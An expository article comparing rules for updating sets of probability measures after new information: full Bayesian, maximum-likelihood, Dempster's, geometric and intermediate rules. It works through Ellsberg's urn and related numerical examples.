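# Comparing update rules for sets of probability measures

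## What is a set of priors, and why does learning from it need a rule?

In decision theory and statistics, a prior is a probability measure that describes what an agent believes before receiving news. It gives every event a probability between 0 and 1, and if two events cannot happen together, the probability that either happens is the sum of their probabilities. When the news arrives, the agent revises the prior by Bayes' rule, dropping the states of the world that the news excludes and rescaling the probabilities of the remaining states so that they sum to 1.

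Economists, statisticians and philosophers also study agents whose information does not single out one prior. Such an agent has a set of priors, which philosophers often call a credal set. Bayes' rule still applies to each prior in the set, but it does not determine which priors the agent should keep after the news, or whether payoffs that the news has ruled out should still matter. Several update rules settle these questions in different ways. They agree whenever the set has a single member, but can lead to opposite choices when it has more.

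A set of priors is usually defined as closed and convex. Convex means that the set contains every weighted average of any two measures in it. Closed means that the set includes its boundary, which guarantees that a worst prior exists for any option the agent might consider. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares the set to a committee, in which each measure is one member's opinion and the opinions together make up the agent's belief.

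### Ellsberg's urn

The best-known reason for holding a set comes from a thought experiment that Daniel Ellsberg published in 1961. *Updating preferences with multiple priors* (Hanany and Klibanoff, 2007) uses a version with 120 balls in an urn instead of Ellsberg's 90. Forty are black, and the other 80 are red or yellow in a proportion the agent doesn't know. One ball will be drawn at random, and the agent chooses between two bets. One pays 1 if the ball is black, the other pays 1 if it is red, and each pays 0 otherwise. The agent then chooses between a second pair of bets, identical to the first except that both also pay 1 if the ball is yellow.

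People typically choose black in the first pair and red in the second. Both times, they are attracted to the bet whose number of winning balls is known. In the first pair, the bet on black has 40 winning balls, while the bet on red has anywhere from 0 to 80. In the second pair, the bet on red wins on any red or yellow ball, and there are 80 of those however they divide between the two colors. The bet on black wins on the 40 black balls plus an unknown number of yellow ones.

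No single probability measure can produce this pattern. An agent that prefers black in the first pair must think black more probable than red, but to prefer red in the second it must think the reverse, because yellow adds the same probability to both bets. Ellsberg concluded in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) that an observer cannot infer meaningful probabilities from such choices, even approximately, but that the behaviour is deliberate and orderly. Leonard Savage, whose axioms of rational choice these preferences violate, was among the people who stuck to them when Ellsberg tried the problem out.

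A defender of single priors can reply that nothing favours red over yellow, so the agent should split the 80 balls evenly, give black and red a probability of 1/3 each, and be indifferent within both pairs. But this treats a guess from symmetry the same as a count of 40 balls, and people who choose as Ellsberg described are responding to the difference between the two.

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1986), in *Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior*, explain such choices differently. They start from a companion example of Ellsberg's with two urns, one of known and one of unknown composition. Someone who bets on the unknown urn has too little information to form a prior, so she considers a set of priors possible. Being averse to uncertainty, she judges a bet by its lowest expected utility over that set, which accounts for the choices people make. Hill (2022) mentions a second, normative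 reason, the charge that nothing justifies the Bayesian demand for precise beliefs. On that view, an agent that settled on exactly 40 red balls would be going beyond its evidence.

### From a set of priors to a choice

An act is an option described by its payoff in each state of the world. Here the states are the three colours, so an act is a list of three payoffs in the order black, red, yellow. The bet on black is (1, 0, 0) when the payoff on yellow is 0 and (1, 0, 1) when it is 1. All payoffs are in units of utility.

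Maxmin expected utility is the decision rule that Gilboa and Schmeidler put on a formal footing. The agent works out the expected utility of an act under every prior in the set and takes the lowest result as the value of the act. In symbols, for an act f, a utility function u and a set of priors C,

V(f) = min over p in C of Σ p(s) · u(f(s)),

where the sum runs over the states s. The agent then picks the act with the highest V.

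Gilboa and Schmeidler derive this formula from conditions on preferences, without first assuming any probabilities. Most of the conditions are standard: the agent can rank all acts consistently, small changes do not cause jumps, and an act that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall. The two distinctive conditions are certainty-independence and uncertainty aversion. Certainty-independence requires that mixing two acts in the same proportion with the same constant act, one that pays the same in every state, never reverses their ranking. (The classical independence axiom requires this for mixtures with any act.) Uncertainty aversion requires that if the agent is indifferent between two acts, a mixture of them is at least as good as either. Preferences satisfy all these conditions exactly when some utility function and some closed, convex set of priors represent them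 by the formula above. The set is unique unless the agent is indifferent between all acts.

Certainty-independence is weaker than the classical axiom because it leaves room for hedging. The urn shows how. Hanany and Klibanoff suppose that the agent has this set of priors:

black 1/3, red α, yellow 2/3 − α, with α anywhere from 1/4 to 5/12.

The agent treats every composition from 30 red and 50 yellow balls to 50 red and 30 yellow balls as possible. A bet on red alone has a lowest expected value of 1/4, and so does a bet on yellow alone. An equal mixture of the two bets pays 1/2 if the ball is red or yellow, so it is worth 1/2 × 2/3 = 1/3 under every prior. Its value stays the same because a lower probability of red always comes with an equally higher probability of yellow.

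The description of the urn allows any number of red balls from 0 to 80, so the narrower range for α reflects the agent's judgement as well as the known facts. One way to get exactly this range is to put a weight of 3/4 on an even split and 1/4 on whichever composition is worst for the act in question. Red then gets at least 3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 0 = 1/4 and at most 3/4 × 1/3 + 1/4 × 2/3 = 5/12. Ellsberg's own decision rule was a compromise of this kind between a best estimate and a worst case, and he described people who act conservatively "without actually expecting the worst". An agent can thus apply a worst-case rule to a moderate set without being wildly pessimistic about the urn.

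Work on sets of priors often summarises a set by its lower and upper probabilities. The lower probability of an event is the smallest probability that any prior in the set gives it, and the upper probability is the largest. Black has a lower and an upper probability of 1/3. Red and yellow each have a lower probability of 1/4 and an upper probability of 5/12. "Red or yellow" has 2/3 for both. Lower probabilities need not add up, since those of red and yellow sum to 1/2 while that of "red or yellow" is 2/3. They also do not always determine the set, because two different sets can share all their lower probabilities, as Gilboa and Schmeidler point out. An agent that stored only the lower and upper probabilities could therefore lose information that it needs later.

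The lower probability of an event is also the maxmin value of a bet that pays 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise. All four of Ellsberg's bets have this form, so their values are easy to find.

| Act | Payoffs (black, red, yellow) | Expected value under a given α | Worst α | Maxmin value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet on black, yellow pays 0 | (1, 0, 0) | 1/3 | any | 1/3 |
| Bet on red, yellow pays 0 | (0, 1, 0) | α | 1/4 | 1/4 |
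| Bet on black, yellow pays 1 | (1, 0, 1) | 1 − α | 5/12 | 7/12 |
| Bet on red, yellow pays 1 | (0, 1, 1) | 2/3 | any | 2/3 |

The agent prefers black by 1/12 when yellow pays 0, and red by 1/12 when yellow pays 1. No single prior can yield this pattern. Any range for α that extends both below and above 1/3 gives the same two preferences, including the full range from 0 to 2/3.

### Why the yellow payoff does not cancel

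Both bets in a pair pay the same amount if the ball is yellow, so under a single prior that amount cannot affect the choice between them. If yellow pays y, then for any one value of α the bet on black is worth 1/3 + y(2/3 − α) and the bet on red is worth α + y(2/3 − α). The difference is 1/3 − α, whatever the value of y.

Savage generalized this into the sure-thing principle: if two acts have the same payoffs outside some event, their ranking does not depend on what those shared payoffs are. *A Rule for Updating Ambiguous Beliefs* (Pires, 2002) explains how this principle supplies a theory of learning with almost nothing added. To find out which of two acts an agent should prefer after learning that an event E has happened, we assign both acts the same payoffs outside E and check how the agent ranked the resulting acts before the news. The ranking is the same whichever shared payoffs we choose,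 so the answer is unambiguous.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer. Under a prior p, the difference in expected utility between the two completed acts equals p(E) times the difference between their expected utilities under p conditioned on E. Since p(E) is positive, both differences have the same sign. Hanany and Klibanoff regard the connection with earlier plans as the main justification for Bayesian updating. An agent with one prior is sure to carry out its plans if and only if it conditions by Bayes' rule.

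With a set of priors, this argument fails because the filler may not cancel. The agent finds the worst prior for each act separately, based on the whole act, including the filler. Two acts can have different worst priors, which can then give the same payoff outside the event different weights.

In the urn one can read the weights off directly. For any yellow payoff y between 0 and 1, the maxmin values are

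bet on black: 1/3 + (1/4)y

bet on red: 1/4 + (5/12)y.

The chance of drawing a black ball is known, so the worst case for the bet on black is the urn with the fewest yellow balls, 30, where the probability of yellow is 1/4. The worst case for the bet on red is the urn with the fewest red balls, which has 50 yellow balls, so the probability of yellow is 5/12. A payment on yellow is worth more to an agent that has bet on red, because yellow is most likely when red is least likely. This is the same hedge as in the earlier mixture. The two lines cross at y = 1/2, where both bets are worth 11/24. The agent bets on black if y is below 1/2 and on red if it is above.

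Savage's method of completing the acts now gives one answer with a filler of 0 and the opposite answer with a filler of 1. The set of priors doesn't determine which filler is correct. Pires writes that outside Savage's framework there is "no single answer to the updating question", and Cohen, Gilboa and colleagues report in *An experimental study of updating ambiguous beliefs* (2000) that theorists had by then given several contradictory answers. The most prominent are the full Bayesian, maximum-likelihood and Dempster–Shafer rules. The lack of agreement matters because most decisions come in sequences. Anyone who uses sets of priors to model investment over time, or a game where players watch each other move, has to assume some way of revising them.

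### The news that the ball is not yellow

Hanany and Klibanoff turn the urn problem into one about learning by having someone tell the agent, after the draw but before the bet, whether the ball is yellow. If it is, both bets pay the same, so the choice doesn't matter. If it is not, the agent must choose between black and red. The probability that the ball is not yellow is 1/3 + α, which ranges from 7/12 to 3/4 across the priors in the set. An update rule determines whether these differences count against some of the priors.

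The agent can also make a plan before it hears anything. A plan to bet on black unless the ball is yellow pays the same as the original bet on black, so the four values in the table are also the values of the four possible plans. The best plan is to bet on black when yellow pays 0, and on red when yellow pays 1.

The agent then learns that the ball is not yellow. In both situations, the ball is now either black or red, and a correct bet pays 1. The situations differ only in what the agent would have received if the ball had been yellow. An agent that considers only what can still happen must rank the bets on black and red the same way in both situations, although it had planned to bet differently in each.

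Three tests distinguish the update rules. A rule keeps plans if the bet the agent judged best before the news is still the one it judges best afterward. A rule avoids dilation if no question can arise for which every possible answer would widen the agent's probability interval for the same event. A rule counts unobserved branches if the payoff on yellow can still affect the choice between black and red after the agent learns that the ball is not yellow.

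Dilation concerns only beliefs and can arise before anyone offers a bet. The other two tests are closely connected in the urn example. The two situations differ only in the yellow payoff, so an agent can strictly prefer to carry out both of its plans only if that payoff still affects its preferences. Hanany and Klibanoff trace the general point to the economist Mark Machina: when an agent's preferences about one event depend on what it would get in another, updating that respects its plans must use more than the observed event.

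## How do the full Bayesian, maximum-likelihood and Dempster–Shafer rules work?

The agent in the urn example has learned that the ball is not yellow and must now bet on black or red. All the rules in this section update the agent's set of priors to new probabilities for black and red without using the payoff on yellow, so each rule conflicts with one of the agent's two plans. The rules differ on which bet the agent should make.

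Under every prior in the set there are 40 black balls, at least 30 red and at least 30 yellow, and the other 20 are red or yellow in an unknown proportion. The news eliminates the 30 balls that are certainly yellow and leaves the 40 black and 30 certainly red ones. The rules differ in how many of the 20 undetermined balls they count as red.

### The full Bayesian rule

Under the full Bayesian rule, the agent applies Bayes' rule to every prior in the set and keeps all the results. After an event E, the new set is

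C_E = { p(· | E) : p in C },

and the lower and upper probabilities of an event A are the smallest and largest values of p(A and E) / p(E) as p ranges over C. Statisticians often call this the generalized Bayes rule, and Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, count it among the most widely used rules for sets of priors. The ratio makes sense only if p(E) is positive. When some priors give E a probability of zero, Grove and Halpern (2009), in *Updating Sets of Probabilities*, drop those priors and condition the rest.

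In the urn, suppose k of the 20 undetermined balls are red. Then 70 + k balls are not yellow and 40 of them are black, so the probability of black given not yellow is 40/(70 + k). This is 4/7 when k = 0 and 4/9 when k = 20. Every value of k from 0 to 20 remains possible, so the probability of black is now between 4/9 and 4/7, and the probability of red is between 3/7 and 5/9.

A bet on black that pays 1 is therefore worth 4/9 to the agent, and the same bet on red is worth 3/7, so the agent bets on black by a margin of 1/63. The two bets again have different worst priors. The worst prior for the bet on black is the urn with 50 red balls, and for the bet on red it is the urn with 30.

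### The maximum-likelihood rule

Gilboa and Schmeidler (1991), in *Updating Ambiguous Beliefs*, proposed a rule that uses the news twice. The agent first treats it as evidence about the priors and keeps only those that gave the event its highest probability:

C*(E) = { p in C : p(E) ≥ q(E) for every q in C }.

The maximum-likelihood rule then conditions each of the remaining measures by Bayes' rule. Its name comes from classical statistics, where a maximum-likelihood estimate is the hypothesis under which the data were most probable.

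The news is most probable when α is 5/12, in the urn with 50 red balls, so only that prior remains. The agent now has precise probabilities of 40/90 = 4/9 for black and 5/9 for red. It bets on red, the opposite of what it would do under the full Bayesian rule.

### Belief functions and Dempster's rule

The third rule belongs to Dempster–Shafer theory, which Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed in the 1960s and 1970s. In this theory, an agent distributes a total mass of 1 over sets of states. If all the mass lies on single states, the result is an ordinary probability measure. Mass on a set of two or more states represents support that the agent has no basis for dividing among them.

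The urn fits this description. The 40 black balls give a mass of 1/3 to black. The 30 balls that are certainly red give 1/4 to red, and the 30 that are certainly yellow give 1/4 to yellow. The 20 undetermined balls give the remaining 1/6 to the set "red or yellow".

The masses determine the lower and upper probabilities. The lower probability of an event is the total mass on sets that lie wholly inside it, since that mass supports the event however one divides it. The upper probability is the total mass on sets that overlap with it. "Not yellow" has a lower probability of 1/3 + 1/4 = 7/12 and an upper probability of 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/6 = 3/4, as in the previous section. A lower probability that comes from masses in this way is called a belief function. One can also calculate the masses from the lower probabilities. The mass on "red or yellow" is the lower probability of that event minus the lower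 probabilities of "red" and "yellow", which is 2/3 − 1/4 − 1/4 = 1/6.

Not every set of priors yields a belief function, because the backward calculation can produce negative masses. Following Judea Pearl, Gong and Meng point out that belief functions often fail to capture imprecise information about conditional probabilities.

To condition on an event by Dempster's rule, the agent intersects every set that carries mass with the event. It discards the mass of any set whose intersection is empty and rescales the rest to sum to 1. Gong and Meng compare the operation to using a cookie cutter in the shape of the event. For "not yellow" it goes as follows:

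- Black lies inside the event and keeps its 1/3.
- Red also lies inside it and keeps its 1/4.
- Yellow has no overlap with the event, so its 1/4 disappears.
- "Red or yellow" shrinks to red, and its 1/6 moves there.

Red now has 1/4 + 1/6 = 5/12 and black has 1/3. Their sum is 3/4, so dividing each by 3/4 gives 4/9 for black and 5/9 for red, the same values as the maximum-likelihood rule gives. Dempster's rule counts all 20 undetermined balls as red.

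In terms of upper probabilities, the rule is

upper(A | E) = upper(A and E) / upper(E),

and the lower probability of A is 1 minus the upper probability of "not A". Unlike the full Bayesian rule, which takes the largest value of a ratio, this formula takes the ratio of two largest values. The numerator and the denominator may come from different priors.

Patrick Suppes and Mario Zanotti proposed the geometric rule in 1977 as an alternative to Dempster's. It has the same form with lower probabilities in place of upper ones:

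lower(A | E) = lower(A and E) / lower(E).

In terms of mass, the agent keeps only the sets that lie entirely inside the event. In the urn example, these are black, with mass 1/3, and red, with mass 1/4. The agent drops the mass on "red or yellow" because the undetermined balls might have been yellow. Dividing by the remaining total of 7/12 gives 4/7 for black and 3/7 for red, the same values as for an urn with 30 red balls. That urn makes the event least likely, so in this example the geometric rule selects the prior at the opposite extreme from the one maximum likelihood selects.

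| Rule | Undetermined balls counted as red | Probability of black | Probability of red | Bet chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Bayesian | any number from 0 to 20 | 4/9 to 4/7 | 3/7 to 5/9 | black |
| Maximum likelihood | 20 | 4/9 | 5/9 | red |
| Dempster's | 20 | 4/9 | 5/9 | red |
| Geometric | 0 | 4/7 | 3/7 | black |

The two precise answers are the endpoints of the full Bayesian interval. Gong and Meng prove that Dempster's rule and the geometric rule never yield a probability outside that interval, though they don't always reduce it to a point.

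### When maximum likelihood and Dempster's rule agree

The agreement in the urn is an instance of a general result. Gilboa and Schmeidler showed that the two rules coincide whenever one can describe the agent's beliefs equally well by a set of priors and by a lower probability of a certain kind. Grove and Halpern spell out the conditions. The set must be convex. It must contain every measure that gives each event at least its lower probability, so that the lower probabilities determine the whole set. And the lower probability must itself satisfy an inequality, also called convexity: for any two events A and B,

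lower(A or B) + lower(A and B) ≥ lower(A) + lower(B).

A lower probability that satisfies this inequality is called a convex capacity. Its core is the set of all probability measures that give every event at least its lower probability. All belief functions are convex capacities.

If a capacity is convex, then for any event A, one prior in its core gives both "A and E" and E their highest probabilities. Dempster's ratio of these two maxima is therefore the conditional probability of A given E under that prior. Maximum likelihood keeps this prior because it maximizes the probability of E. Every other prior the rule keeps gives E the same probability and "A and E" no higher a probability, so none gives A a higher conditional probability. The two rules therefore produce the same upper probabilities, and the same lower ones.

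Outside this class, the rules can give different results. For example, suppose there are three states: "A and B", "B without A" and "not B". The set of priors consists of (0.1, 0.4, 0.5), (0.4, 0, 0.6) and all mixtures of the two. The agent learns B, which has probability 0.5 under the first prior and 0.4 under the second.

Maximum likelihood keeps only the first prior, which gives A an updated probability of 0.1/0.5 = 0.2. Dempster's formula divides the largest probability of "A and B", which is 0.4 in the second prior, by the largest probability of B, which is 0.5 in the first. The upper probability of A is therefore 0.8. The largest probability of "B without A" is also 0.4, so the upper probability of "not A" is 0.8 and the lower probability of A is 0.2. Under the full Bayesian rule, the probability of A ranges from 0.2 to 1, because the second prior gives "B without A" a probability of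 0.

An agent that has to bet on or against A then chooses differently under each rule. The bet on A is worth 0.2 under all three. The bet against A is worth 0.8 under maximum likelihood, so the agent bets against A. It is worth 0.2 under Dempster's formula, so the agent is indifferent, and 0 under the full Bayesian rule, so the agent bets on A.

The lower probabilities in this example form a belief function, but the set is smaller than that function's core. For example, the measure (0.4, 0.1, 0.5) satisfies all the lower probabilities but is not a mixture of the two priors. It gives A a probability of 0.8 after conditioning on B, which is where Dempster's upper value comes from. Dempster's rule includes such measures because it uses only the lower probabilities, while maximum likelihood and the full Bayesian rule use the set itself.

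### Learning from complete ignorance

The case for the full Bayesian rule is that the agent discards no priors. A single observation that was somewhat less likely under one prior than under others is weak grounds for dropping that prior if the agent had reason to take it seriously before. The order of the news also doesn't matter, because, as Grove and Halpern note, conditioning every prior on one event and then on another gives the same set as conditioning on both at once. The rule also avoids the sure losses that can arise under Dempster's rule and the geometric rule.

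Under the full Bayesian rule, some agents can never learn. Suppose an agent knows nothing about A, so its lower probability is 0 and its upper probability is 1. Some prior in the set then gives A a probability of 0, and another gives it a probability of 1. Conditioning either prior on an event to which it gave positive probability leaves its probability for A unchanged. Since the agent keeps both priors, the interval stays at 0 to 1 however much evidence the agent gets. Gong and Meng prove this for the full Bayesian rule and the geometric rule, and show that Dempster's rule can avoid it.

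They illustrate the difference with an example from the statistician Andrew Gelman. A boxer is about to fight a wrestler, and someone tosses a fair coin. The agent knows nothing about the fighters or any connection between the fight and the coin. A witness then reports that either the coin landed heads and the boxer won, or it landed tails and the wrestler won.

Under the full Bayesian rule, the boxer's chance of having won can still be anything from 0 to 1. Under Dempster's rule, the agent starts with a mass of 1/2 on "heads, and either fighter wins" and 1/2 on "tails, and either fighter wins". Intersecting these sets with the report leaves 1/2 on "heads and the boxer" and 1/2 on "tails and the wrestler", so the boxer's chance is now exactly 1/2.

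Gong and Meng argue that each answer suits a different reading of the report. If the witness happened to see both events and noticed that they matched, nothing connects the fair coin to the fight, and the wide interval is reasonable. If the witness knew that the coin decides the fight, then the fight has the same odds as the coin, and 1/2 is right. With a single probability model, the agent would have to specify which of these it had learned, but with a set of priors, it makes that assumption implicitly when it chooses an update rule.

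Dempster's rule would also have given exactly 1/2 if the witness had reported the opposite match. The agent could have predicted this before hearing the report, so it is doubtful that the report provided any information about the boxer. Replacing ignorance with a precise probability is an advantage only if the evidence justifies it.

The full Bayesian rule's weakness can also be avoided fairly easily. Heyen (2017), in *Ambiguity aversion under maximum-likelihood updating*, notes that an agent can learn the truth under this rule as long as its set contains no prior that already gives one hypothesis a probability of 1. Suppose an urn holds one black ball, one white ball and a third of unknown colour, and the priors give a black third ball probabilities from 1/4 to 3/4. Draws with replacement are twice as likely to be black if the third ball is black, so each black draw doubles the odds that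 it is. After ten black draws, the lowest probability has risen from 1/4 to above 0.99, as the odds have gone from 1 to 3 to 1,024 to 3. If the set had also included a prior that gave a white third ball a probability of 1, the lower probability of a black third ball would still be 0.

So the impossibility result applies to an agent that admits every prior, including the dogmatic ones. But an agent that rules out dogmatic priors in advance can't represent complete ignorance, which is one of the states that sets of priors were meant to represent.

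### Discarding priors too quickly

Maximum likelihood lets an agent learn which of its priors to trust. Economists may find this attractive, since people lose faith in a forecaster who thought the actual outcome unlikely. But the rule doesn't account for how much better one prior did than another. In the urn example, the news had a probability of 3/4 under the surviving prior and 7/12 under the worst of the dropped ones. A Bayesian who had given those two priors equal weight would raise the weight on the first to 9/16, while the maximum-likelihood agent becomes certain of it.

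The effect is stronger with a larger set. If the agent had started with every composition from 0 to 80 red balls, a single ball that was not yellow would have convinced it that the urn contained no yellow balls. Maximum likelihood takes the agent from wide uncertainty to a firm conclusion in one step, while the full Bayesian rule might never reduce that uncertainty.

Kovach (2015), in *Ambiguity and Partial Bayesian Updating*, objects to both extremes with the example of an investor who consults three experts. Their probabilities for the economy growing, staying constant and shrinking are (7/12, 1/3, 1/12), (1/6, 2/3, 1/6) and (1/12, 1/3, 7/12). The investor then learns that unemployment has risen, which rules out growth. The experts had put the probability of no growth at 5/12, 5/6 and 11/12.

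Under the full Bayesian rule, the investor gives the first expert as much standing as the third, despite the first's poor forecast. Under maximum likelihood, she listens only to the third, although the second's forecast was almost as good. The choice makes a large difference, because after the news the second expert puts the probability of a constant economy at 4/5 and the third puts it at only 4/11.

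A more serious problem is that early evidence can eliminate priors that later evidence would have favoured. Suppose a ball is red, blue, green or white, and the set consists of mixtures of the priors (0.2, 0.2, 0.5, 0.1) and (0.6, 0.2, 0, 0.2). An agent first learns that the ball is not white. The first prior gave this a probability of 0.9 and the second 0.8, so only the first is kept. The agent then learns that the ball is not green, and gives red a probability of 1/2.

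If the agent had heard both facts at once, it would have compared probabilities of 0.4 and 0.8 for "red or blue", kept the second prior, and given red a probability of 3/4. It would also have reached 3/4 if it had heard the facts in reverse order. Kovach calls this a primacy effect and connects it with psychological evidence that the order of information affects people's beliefs. This may count in the rule's favour as a description of human behaviour, but it is hard to defend as advice, since the agent ends up with the same facts in each case. Grove and Halpern note that Dempster's rule doesn't depend on the order, so maximum likelihood doesn't either when the conditions for the coincidence result hold.

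### Heyen's two urns

Heyen shows that maximum likelihood can even make a cautious agent look bold. The example uses two copies of the three-ball urn. In the risky urn, a fair coin decided the colour of the third ball. In the ambiguous urn, the agent does not know how that colour was chosen, and the agent's set contains every prior over the two possible compositions. A bet pays 1 if the next ball is black.

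Before any draws, the bet on the risky urn is worth 1/2. The same bet on the ambiguous urn is worth 1/3, because the worst prior gives probability 1 to the third ball being white. The agent prefers the risky urn, as people usually do in Ellsberg's experiments. It then sees one black ball drawn from each urn and replaced.

For the risky urn, Bayes' rule raises the probability of a black third ball from 1/2 to 2/3, so the bet is now worth 2/3 × 2/3 + 1/3 × 1/3 = 5/9. For the ambiguous urn, the prior that made a black draw most likely assigns probability 1 to a black third ball. The agent keeps only this prior, so the bet is worth 2/3. The agent now prefers the ambiguous urn, even though it saw the same draw from both.

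Heyen's own calculation uses a milder version of the rule, which keeps every prior that gave the draw at least 4/5 of the highest probability any prior gave it. These priors put a probability of at most 2/5 on the third ball being white, which conditioning lowers to at most 1/4. The ambiguous bet is then worth 3/4 × 2/3 + 1/4 × 1/3 = 7/12, still more than 5/9.

Comparing two cautious agents removes the need for the risky urn. The second agent starts with a narrower set than the first, in which the probability that the third ball is black lies between 1/4 and 3/4. Before the draw, it values the ambiguous bet at 5/12, more than the first agent's 1/3. After the draw, with the same 4/5 threshold, it values the bet at 11/21, less than the first agent's 7/12. The first agent has become the more confident of the two because its larger set included an extreme prior that happened to fit the draw best.

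Lowering the threshold does not always prevent the reversal. In this example any value below 3/4 prevents it after one draw, but Heyen proves that for every threshold above zero, the reversal returns with some larger urn and some run of black draws. Only the full Bayesian rule always avoids it, because an agent that starts with more priors always ends with at least as many. In Heyen's urn, though, a full Bayesian agent with the complete set would keep valuing the ambiguous bet at 1/3 however many black balls it saw. The example is therefore a strong objection to maximum likelihood, but not evidence that the full Bayesian rule handles complete ignorance any better.

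### Rules between the extremes

Kovach's partial Bayesian rule generalizes the threshold in Heyen's calculation. The agent keeps each prior p for which

p(E) ≥ t × (the highest probability of E in the set),

and conditions those that pass. A threshold t of 0 gives the full Bayesian rule and a threshold of 1 gives maximum likelihood. The threshold can vary with the event, so an agent may draw weaker conclusions from a source it considers unreliable. Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider had already used a version with a fixed threshold to model long-run learning and the reaction of asset prices to news.

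Cheng (2019), in *Relative Maximum Likelihood Updating of Ambiguous Beliefs*, takes a different route between the same end points. The agent doesn't test priors one by one. It pulls the whole set towards the maximum-likelihood priors, replacing it with the mixtures

w × p + (1 − w) × q, with p in C*(E) and q in C,

and then conditions every member. The weight w runs from 0 for the full Bayesian rule to 1 for maximum likelihood.

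In the urn example, a small change in the update rule can change the decision. Under Cheng's rule, the new range for α runs from 1/4 + w/6 to 5/12. The lowest probability of red after the news is (3 + 2w)/(7 + 2w), while that of black stays at 4/9. These are equal at w = 1/10, so an agent that leans further towards maximum likelihood than this bets on red. Kovach's rule keeps all the priors when t is at most 7/9, and the bet switches from black to red once t exceeds 4/5.

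With only one unknown quantity, as in this urn, the two rules produce the same ranges for suitable values of w and t, but they differ in richer sets. Kovach considers an urn with red, blue and yellow balls and the set of all mixtures of three priors, (0.45, 0.45, 0.1), (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) and (0.1, 0.3, 0.6). The news that the ball is not yellow has a probability of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 under these priors. With w = 1/2, Cheng's rule drops the second prior, which gave the news a probability of 0.8, but keeps the midpoint of the first and third, which gave it only 0.65. Kovach's rule never drops a prior while keeping one that gave the news a lower probability.

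In the same example, an intermediate rule can produce a preference that neither extreme produces. Under the full Bayesian rule, red and blue each range from 1/4 to 3/4 after the news, and under maximum likelihood each has exactly 1/2, so in both cases the agent is indifferent between betting on red and on blue. With a threshold of 13/18, however, the lowest probability of red rises to 11/26 while blue's stays at 1/4, and the agent strictly prefers red. This happens because the priors that favoured blue had made yellow likely, so the news counts against them.

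Hill (2022), in *Updating confidence in beliefs*, bases updating on the agent's confidence in its beliefs. After the news, the agent keeps the conditional beliefs it is more confident in and gives up the others. Kovach notes that this framework includes the partial Bayesian rule as a special case, along with the two extremes. Hill claims that it also avoids their trouble with complete ignorance and can handle events to which the agent had given no probability, such as a crisis. However, the agent needs a ranking of its beliefs by confidence as well as a set of priors.

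These refinements matter for applied work, where economists usually assume the full Bayesian rule. Cheng re-examines a model of persuasion by Dorian Beauchêne and colleagues, in which a sender gains by giving a receiver deliberately ambiguous information. In one of their examples, the ambiguous scheme beats the best unambiguous one if the receiver follows the full Bayesian rule, but does strictly worse if the receiver moves even slightly towards maximum likelihood. For the same example, Cheng constructs another ambiguous scheme that beats the best unambiguous one for every value of w.

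### Which rule do people follow?

An urn like the one above can help test which rule people follow, because after the news a full Bayesian agent bets on black and a maximum-likelihood agent bets on red. Cohen and colleagues used Ellsberg's setting to compare these two rules as descriptions of behaviour. However, the full Bayesian agent prefers black by only 1/63, and an agent whose rule lies between the two can also bet on red. A single choice therefore distinguishes the two rules from each other better than it distinguishes either from the rules between them.

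Cheng argues that some results of a 2019 experiment by Yucheng Liang fit the relative maximum-likelihood rule if the weight w depends on the news. The subjects' choices correspond to a w below 1/2 after good news, which is closer to the full Bayesian rule, and a w above 1/2 after bad news, which is closer to maximum likelihood. Cheng interpreted the data after the fact, and a rule whose weight can vary by event can fit many patterns. If the interpretation is correct, these subjects follow neither the full Bayesian rule nor maximum likelihood, and no fixed weight between the two describes them.

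## What does each rule assume would have been paid if the event had not happened?

Each classical rule corresponds to assuming some payoff for a yellow ball, regardless of what the agent would actually have received. The agent fills in this payoff for every act, ranks the resulting acts by its original preferences, and keeps that ranking after learning that the ball is not yellow. If the assumed payoff is high, "not yellow" is bad news, so the worst prior tends to be one that makes "not yellow" likely. If the payoff is low, "not yellow" is good news, and the worst prior tends to make it unlikely.

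### One filler for every act

In the work that introduced the maximum-likelihood rule, Gilboa and Schmeidler place two requirements on any update rule. If the agent learns nothing, its preferences must not change. If it learns that E has happened, its preferences must depend only on payoffs in E, a condition called consequentialism.

They then describe a family of rules that meet both requirements. Each rule fixes an act h. To compare two acts f and g after E, the rule keeps their payoffs in E and replaces their payoffs outside E with those of h. The agent prefers f to g given E exactly when it preferred the modified f to the modified g before learning that E had happened. This is Savage's method with the payoffs outside E chosen in advance. Since h is the same for all acts and has no connection with the agent's real prospects outside E, those prospects cannot affect the ranking.

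If payoffs lie between 0 and 1, one can turn the ranking into a value. With V for the maxmin value, as before, the value of f given E is

[V(f on E, h off E) − V(0 on E, h off E)] / [V(1 on E, h off E) − V(0 on E, h off E)].

The subtraction removes what the agent would get from h alone, and the division scales the result so that a sure payoff of 1 in E has value 1. With a single prior p, h cancels, so the numerator is p(E) times the conditional expected utility of f. The denominator is p(E), so the rule reduces to Bayes' rule.

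With a set of priors, the result depends on h. Suppose h pays 1, the best payoff, and f is a bet that pays 1 if A happens. The completed bet loses only in "E without A", so its maxmin value is 1 − upper(E without A). An act that pays 0 in E and 1 elsewhere is worth 1 − upper(E), and one that pays 1 everywhere is worth 1. The formula becomes

[upper(E) − upper(E without A)] / upper(E) = 1 − upper(E without A) / upper(E),

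which is the lower probability of A under Dempster's rule.

Now let h pay 0, the worst payoff. The completed bet wins only in "A and E", so it is worth lower(A and E). A bet that pays 0 everywhere is worth 0, and a bet that pays 1 in E and 0 elsewhere is worth lower(E). The formula therefore gives lower(A and E) / lower(E), which is the geometric rule.

The urn confirms both results. The maxmin values in the middle columns come from the same calculations as the agent's original plans.

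| Payoff filled in on yellow | Completed bet on black | Completed bet on red | 0 unless yellow | 1 unless yellow | Value of black | Value of red |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7/12 | 2/3 | 1/4 | 1 | 4/9 | 5/9 |
| 0 | 1/3 | 1/4 | 0 | 7/12 | 4/7 | 3/7 |

In the first row, for example, black is worth (7/12 − 1/4) / (1 − 1/4) = 4/9.

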